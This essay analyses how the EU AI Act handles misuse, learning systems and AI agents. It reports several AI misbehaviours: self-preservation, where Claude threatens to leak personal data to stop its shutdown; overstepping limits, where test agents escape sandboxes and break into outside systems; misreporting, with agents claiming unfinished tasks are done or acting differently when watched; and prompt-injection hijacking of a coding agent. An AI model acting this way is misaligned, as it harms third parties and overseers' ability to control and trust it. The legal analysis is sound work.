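Suppose a developer sells a general assistant, built on its own model, with terms that forbid recruitment use. In January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties begin for the listed uses, which include recruitment, a haulage company uploads 300 applications for office jobs and asks the assistant to rank them. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) notes that the draft guidelines treat analysing and filtering applications as a single high-risk activity if it may restrict access to jobs. Having a manager read the ranking doesn't change that, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and doesn't exempt systems that have it.

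Now suppose the developer's website has a page for HR departments, with a story about a customer who drew up shortlists in minutes. Under the draft guidelines, the assistant was high-risk from the day it went on sale, despite the ban in its terms and whether or not anyone had used it to rank applicants. The developer should have tested it for recruitment and completed a conformity assessment, and the haulage company is an ordinary deployer.

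If the developer has instead excluded recruitment everywhere, and advertises nothing that contradicts this, the assistant is not high-risk when sold. The haulage company probably becomes the provider by giving it a new purpose, though the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle whether simply using a system against its terms is enough to make a company the provider. As the provider, the company would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a model whose inner workings it has never seen, and Article 25(2) would not require the developer to cooperate.

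Article 25(4) might help a little. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI system or model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A developer that forbids the use is unlikely to sign such an agreement, and the text does not explain how this duty fits with the exception for developers that have excluded high-risk uses.

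The haulage company would struggle even to measure the assistant's errors. Suppose the assistant wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, like the hiring tool discussed earlier, and that 60 of the applicants are qualified women and 60 are qualified men. The standard error of the measured gap, roughly the amount by which chance typically shifts it, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 60 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 60) ≈ 0.079,

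or about eight percentage points. A real gap of ten points would be hard to tell from luck. With 1,000 qualified applicants of each sex, the standard error falls to about two points and the gap is unmistakable. The developer could run a test of that size, but the law would place the duty on the haulage company.

Supervision would also be divided. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both the model and the system, so it would decide whether the developer had really excluded recruitment. A national authority would supervise the haulage company.

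Foreseeable misuse does not apply to the ranking in either version of the story. If the developer's marketing invites recruitment, ranking applicants is an intended use. If the developer properly excludes recruitment, Article 9 does not bind the developer, and ranking is the whole purpose for the haulage company. The concept would matter if the developer sold the assistant for another listed use, such as grading exams, and excluded only recruitment. The developer would then have to evaluate the risk that customers rank applicants anyway.

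A defender of Article 25 could reply that the haulage company should bear the consequences because it broke its contract. That seems a fair way to divide responsibility between the two companies, but the applicants have less reason to be satisfied with it. The company now responsible for their safety is the one least able to ensure it, and may not know that it has become a provider.

### The ban on intimate-image systems

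In 2026 the legislature took a different approach and responded to one kind of misuse with a ban. "Nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, had existed since at least 2019. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its general-purpose chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised versions of photographs of real women and some children. In January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Without mentioning Grok, the recitals to the ban refer to the "widespread use" of AI systems that generate such material since the AI Act was adopted, and describe it as sexual violence and abuse, in particular against women.

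The resulting ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It also covers systems that nobody built for the purpose if they foreseeably produce such material, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) describes the ban as conditional, with top-tier penalties. Under the Act, these are fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

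A provider can act on this ban much more easily than on a general duty to foresee misuse. It knows which output to look for and can hire testers to try to produce it. It also has some idea of when it has done enough, because the recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must still foresee how people will try to get around the safeguards.

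Dropping the test of intended purpose probably matters more than naming the misuse, though. The Act also names recruitment in its list of high-risk uses, but a developer can avoid the high-risk rules by excluding recruitment from its system's intended purpose. Writing "no nude images" in the terms does not avoid the ban, because liability depends on what the system can readily produce and how well the provider has protected it.

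The ban is also easier to apply because the harm is largely visible in the output. An image does not show whether the person in it consented, however, and the recitals expect systems made for such images to include a way of collecting and demonstrating consent. Misuse is harder to identify when a system ranks job applicants, because a list in order of merit looks the same whether it is for an employer or for a careers adviser running a practice exercise, and an employer may lawfully use AI to rank people if the system meets the requirements. A rule modelled on the ban could require general assistants to have reasonable safeguards against unassessed recruitment use, such as a refusal or a warning when someone uploads a batch of CVs and asks for a ranking. It would cover the developer in the haulage example but would also obstruct some harmless requests.

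Naming misuses one at a time is also slow. The ban came seven years after the first well-known nudification app. The legislature could act within months of the Grok affair partly because it could add the ban to an amending law that the Commission had already proposed in November 2025. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by itself, under certain conditions, but a new prohibition needs legislation.

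## Systems that learn and act after release

A provider carries out most of the Act's procedure before the first sale. This works for a chair, which changes only through wear after the maker tests it. It works less well for some AI systems. A system that keeps learning from new data may come to differ from the version the provider tested. An AI agent, which pursues a goal through many actions and tools with limited human supervision, may do things that no test included.

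The EU AI Act doesn't quite treat a system as finished on the day of sale. It requires continuous risk management, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same customer.

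Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The assessment then covers a range of future versions instead of a single one.

### A sepsis alarm

Suppose a hospital buys a program that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program retrains every month on the hospital's records. The provider's documentation says retraining may change only how much weight the program gives to temperature, pulse and blood results. It also requires the program, after each retraining, to catch at least 85% of the sepsis cases in a fixed set of past cases that doctors have reviewed. At release it catches 88%.

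In the first year the hospital opens a cancer ward. Many of the new patients have weak immune systems and may not run a fever when infected, so the program learns to rely less on temperature. It now catches 90% of the reviewed cases. The program differs from the one the notified body examined, but the provider planned for this kind of change and the result is within the limit, so nobody has to assess it again.

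In the second year, nurses give antibiotics as soon as the alarm sounds, and many patients recover before anyone records sepsis. The program counts those alarms as false and learns to sound fewer. It now catches only 78% of the reviewed cases, so it would miss 44 out of 200 patients with sepsis, compared with 24 at release. The provider did not plan for this change, and the program is less accurate than the assessment allowed. Keeping the new version in use would probably be a substantial modification. The provider can restore an earlier version or start a new assessment.

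The rule works here because the provider chose a good limit. If the provider had tested each version on the hospital's latest records, the program would have seemed to improve as it got worse, because those records also count successfully treated patients as false alarms. Article 43(4) doesn't specify how wide the planned range may be. A notified body could object to a lax limit in a medical device, but the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system, so it can set a lax limit without anyone objecting before the sale.

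Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, see a deeper mismatch between product law and continuous change. They describe a test from the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding manual on EU product rules. Updated software counts as a new product if three conditions hold:

- the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate;
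- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased;
- somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

This fits an update that a company sends out on a particular day, but the sepsis alarm got worse over several months without anyone delivering anything. Article 43(4) removes part of the difficulty because it also applies to a system that remains in use where it is. But someone still has to decide when a slow decline became a modification, and there is no good way to do that without a measurable limit.

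### Misuse, hijacking and unintended methods

An agent can behave in new ways when somebody gives it a new tool or task, even if its underlying model never changes. People often call any resulting harm "misuse", but the word can refer to quite different failures.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) cite a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers, probably backed by the Chinese state, misused agents built on Anthropic's model Claude. Such abuse of a high-risk agent counts as foreseeable misuse if it was predictable.

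Sometimes an outsider hijacks someone else's agent. In another example from Gardhouse and colleagues, hidden instructions on a website led a Google coding agent to steal its user's login details, though the user had done nothing wrong. The relevant provision is Article 15(5), on cybersecurity. They think its list of attacks suits agents badly because it concentrates on tampering with data, models and inputs, whereas a hijacker can also combine actions that look harmless individually. But the article's general duty does seem wide enough to include hijacking.

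Sometimes the agent pursues its assigned task by means that nobody wanted. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude had a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails, which revealed that managers planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had misused or hijacked Claude. In the Act's terms, this is a risk of intended use, which the provider of a high-risk system must identify if it is known or foreseeable. So the definition of misuse matters less for agents than the critics' emphasis suggests, and most of the dispute is about what a provider can foresee.

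### What the Act assumes about agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system's boundary can be drawn at release, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. Agents fit none of these assumptions well. What an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions, which a deployer may change after buying it, and its risks vary with its surroundings. The model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the deployer share responsibility, while the makers of the tools fall outside the Act's main categories.

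Critics also point out that deployers may have the most control over an agent in use, but the EU AI Act requires comparatively little of them. Their duties relating to performance are to monitor the system and keep its logs. Article 15 makes the provider responsible for accuracy, which is hard to define for many of the tasks people give to agents. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no correct answer to compare its decisions with.

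Testing before release can also be less reliable for AI agents than for products such as chairs, whose stability does not depend on whether they are being tested. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise.

Their objection to Article 9 is less convincing. Because Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, they conclude that the article arguably does not deal adequately with harm from emergent behaviour that the provider did not foresee. But a provider can often reduce a risk without predicting how it will arise. The maker of a purchasing agent may not know what the agent will buy, but can still cap its spending. Article 9(3) does exclude harm that depends mainly on the deployer's choices, such as connecting a scheduling agent to the hospital pharmacy,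 if neither design nor a warning would help.

### The vending-machine trials

Gardhouse and colleagues' main example is a small vending-machine shop that Anthropic had Claude run in its office for about a month in 2025. The agent had to choose stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the shop lost money. The agent once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When somebody told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

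Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models and more oversight, including a second agent that acted as chief executive. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. It lost more than $1,000 according to Gardhouse and colleagues, although the newspaper's headline put the loss at "hundreds of dollars".

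Gardhouse and colleagues write that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative ways in which customers would derail the agent. That is true of the blazer and the fish, but the general problem was foreseeable. Anyone who lets office workers haggle with a machine should expect them to try for free goods, and after the first trial Anthropic knew they would succeed. The *Journal* trial is therefore better evidence about testing than about foresight. A provider that had tested the system only in Anthropic's offices would have had good reason to think it was ready, but a different group of customers showed that it was not.

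These were two trials of one system, using models that are now out of date, and a vending machine is not a high-risk use. They still show that a provider can foresee a kind of failure, try to prevent it and see it happen again somewhere else.

### Foresight of a kind of harm

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, calling the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose and on reasonably foreseeable misuse its "foundational flaw". An agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and chooses its next action, and its path can differ from one run to the next. The paper argues that this makes all intermediate actions "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer".

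The conclusion doesn't follow, because an insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will crash, and what the crashes will cost, without knowing which ones will. Osmond and Jego also undermine the claim elsewhere in the paper. When they criticise the British data protection regulator, they write that an agent is strictly bound by its instructions and the tools it can access, and they blame developers for failing to restrict its access to personal data. If developers control an agent's range of possible actions, they can foresee quite a lot about what it will do.

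One reply is that the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse already includes interaction with other AI systems. This helps when one agent manipulates another, or when several systems produce a result none would produce alone. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins, though Article 9 would not apply to them because petrol pricing is not on the high-risk list. But the definition covers only use outside the intended purpose, so it leaves out an agent that does its assigned job by bad means.

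A better reply is that the law may require foresight of a kind of harm without requiring foresight of each step that leads to it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a well-known British negligence case, Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy exploring it knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could reasonably have predicted, and was severely burned. The House of Lords still held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of injury.

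That case doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, but the Act's wording supports the same reading. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, and the Act defines risk without mentioning the sequence of events that leads to the harm. The Blue Guide's test for software updates likewise includes whether the nature of the hazard has changed. The systemic risks in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, such as loss of control, are also kinds of harm.

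The reply has a limit, because any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. The vending machine's designers could have predicted that "the agent may cause loss", but this would not have helped them prevent it. Predicting that "customers may talk the agent into giving things away" would have given them a reason to stop it from offering discounts. A provider has to find the right description before an accident, without the hindsight available to a court. Osmond and Jego are right that this is harder for agents than for chairs, but the difference is one of degree.

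### Controls outside the model

Nannini and colleagues give a more favourable account of how the Act applies to agents. The Act has no separate category for agents, and they regard this as a deliberate choice to regulate systems by what they do. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings is subject to few requirements, even if both use the same technology. They also think the first assessment can cover much of an agent's flexibility. Choosing tools from a documented list, or adapting within a single session, is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw the behaviour, tested it and recorded it.

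They argue that the provider should put the important limits outside the model. An agent that summarises emails needs permission to read them but not to send or delete them. If the software that connects it to the mailbox offers no delete function, the agent cannot delete anything, whatever it infers from its instructions. They describe an instruction not to delete files as a suggestion that the model may or may not follow. Where an agent can do something irreversible, such as making a payment, a person may have to approve the action first. These are ordinary product-safety measures, like a guard on a saw, and they work without the provider having to predict every step the agent takes.

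The hardest case for Nannini and colleagues is an agent whose behaviour drifts because it finds new ways to combine its tools or accumulates memory that changes what it does. They want providers to keep dated records of each agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the version they assessed, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. They conclude that a provider cannot legally sell a high-risk agent whose drift it cannot trace, because the agent cannot meet the Act's requirements. They describe this as the current legal position, but the legislature has postponed the high-risk duties, so providers will not face them until December 2027 at the earliest.

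This preserves the Act's logic but makes the Act somewhat less useful. Nannini and colleagues concede that mature methods for evaluating such drift do not yet exist. Monitoring may also be unreliable if it depends on the agent's own reports, since one study they cite found agents reporting tasks as finished when the state of the system showed otherwise. A strict authority could keep many useful agents off the market, because letting them in would mean accepting very weak evidence.

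They also identify a gap unrelated to drift. If an agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, the EU's general rules on consumer product safety probably do not cover it, because their definition of a product leaves out standalone software. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover standalone software, but it deals with cybersecurity, and the duties on systemic risk concern harm on a far larger scale. So no EU law requires the provider of an agent like the vending agent to show, before selling it, that its normal operation or foreseeable misuse will not harm people.

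### Tests before release

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached other organisations' systems during tests. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported OpenAI's statement that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the models had internet access even though their instructions stated that they had none.

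Anthropic found no evidence that a model had pursued a goal of its own. The models were carrying out their assigned tasks, and mostly assumed, wrongly, that the real systems were part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, and the newest stopped. The agents had pursued their tasks in unintended ways, but no customer had misused them and no one had hijacked them. Anthropic explains that safety testing comes before release because developers do not yet know what a model can do. This makes a duty to foresee harm circular, because the testing a developer needs to do to foresee the harm can also cause it.

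It is unclear whether the Act applied at all. Most of its duties begin when a provider markets a system or model or puts it into service, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. According to MLex (2026), the dispute is about how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data. That definition seems to fit a planned trial, such as one on a hospital ward, better than an accidental escape.

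The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 gives this some support, because it exempts developers from the duties for models used in purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to serving others and do not affect people's rights. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which suggests that the duties may apply before release. But a company may not yet be the legal provider of a model it has only tested.

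The answer could therefore differ from one incident to another. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 as well as an internal research model. If Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was already on the market at the time of the test, an exemption for work before marketing would be a weak defence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, argued that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Uuk's argument is a good reason to change the law if necessary, but it doesn't settle what the present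 text covers.

Such a law could instead attach the duties to the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that California and New York have done this for the largest AI developers, which leaves out capable agents from smaller ones. Duties of this kind can apply before a model reaches the market.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. It had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a Commission spokesperson says that it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies, although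 some headlines called this an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.
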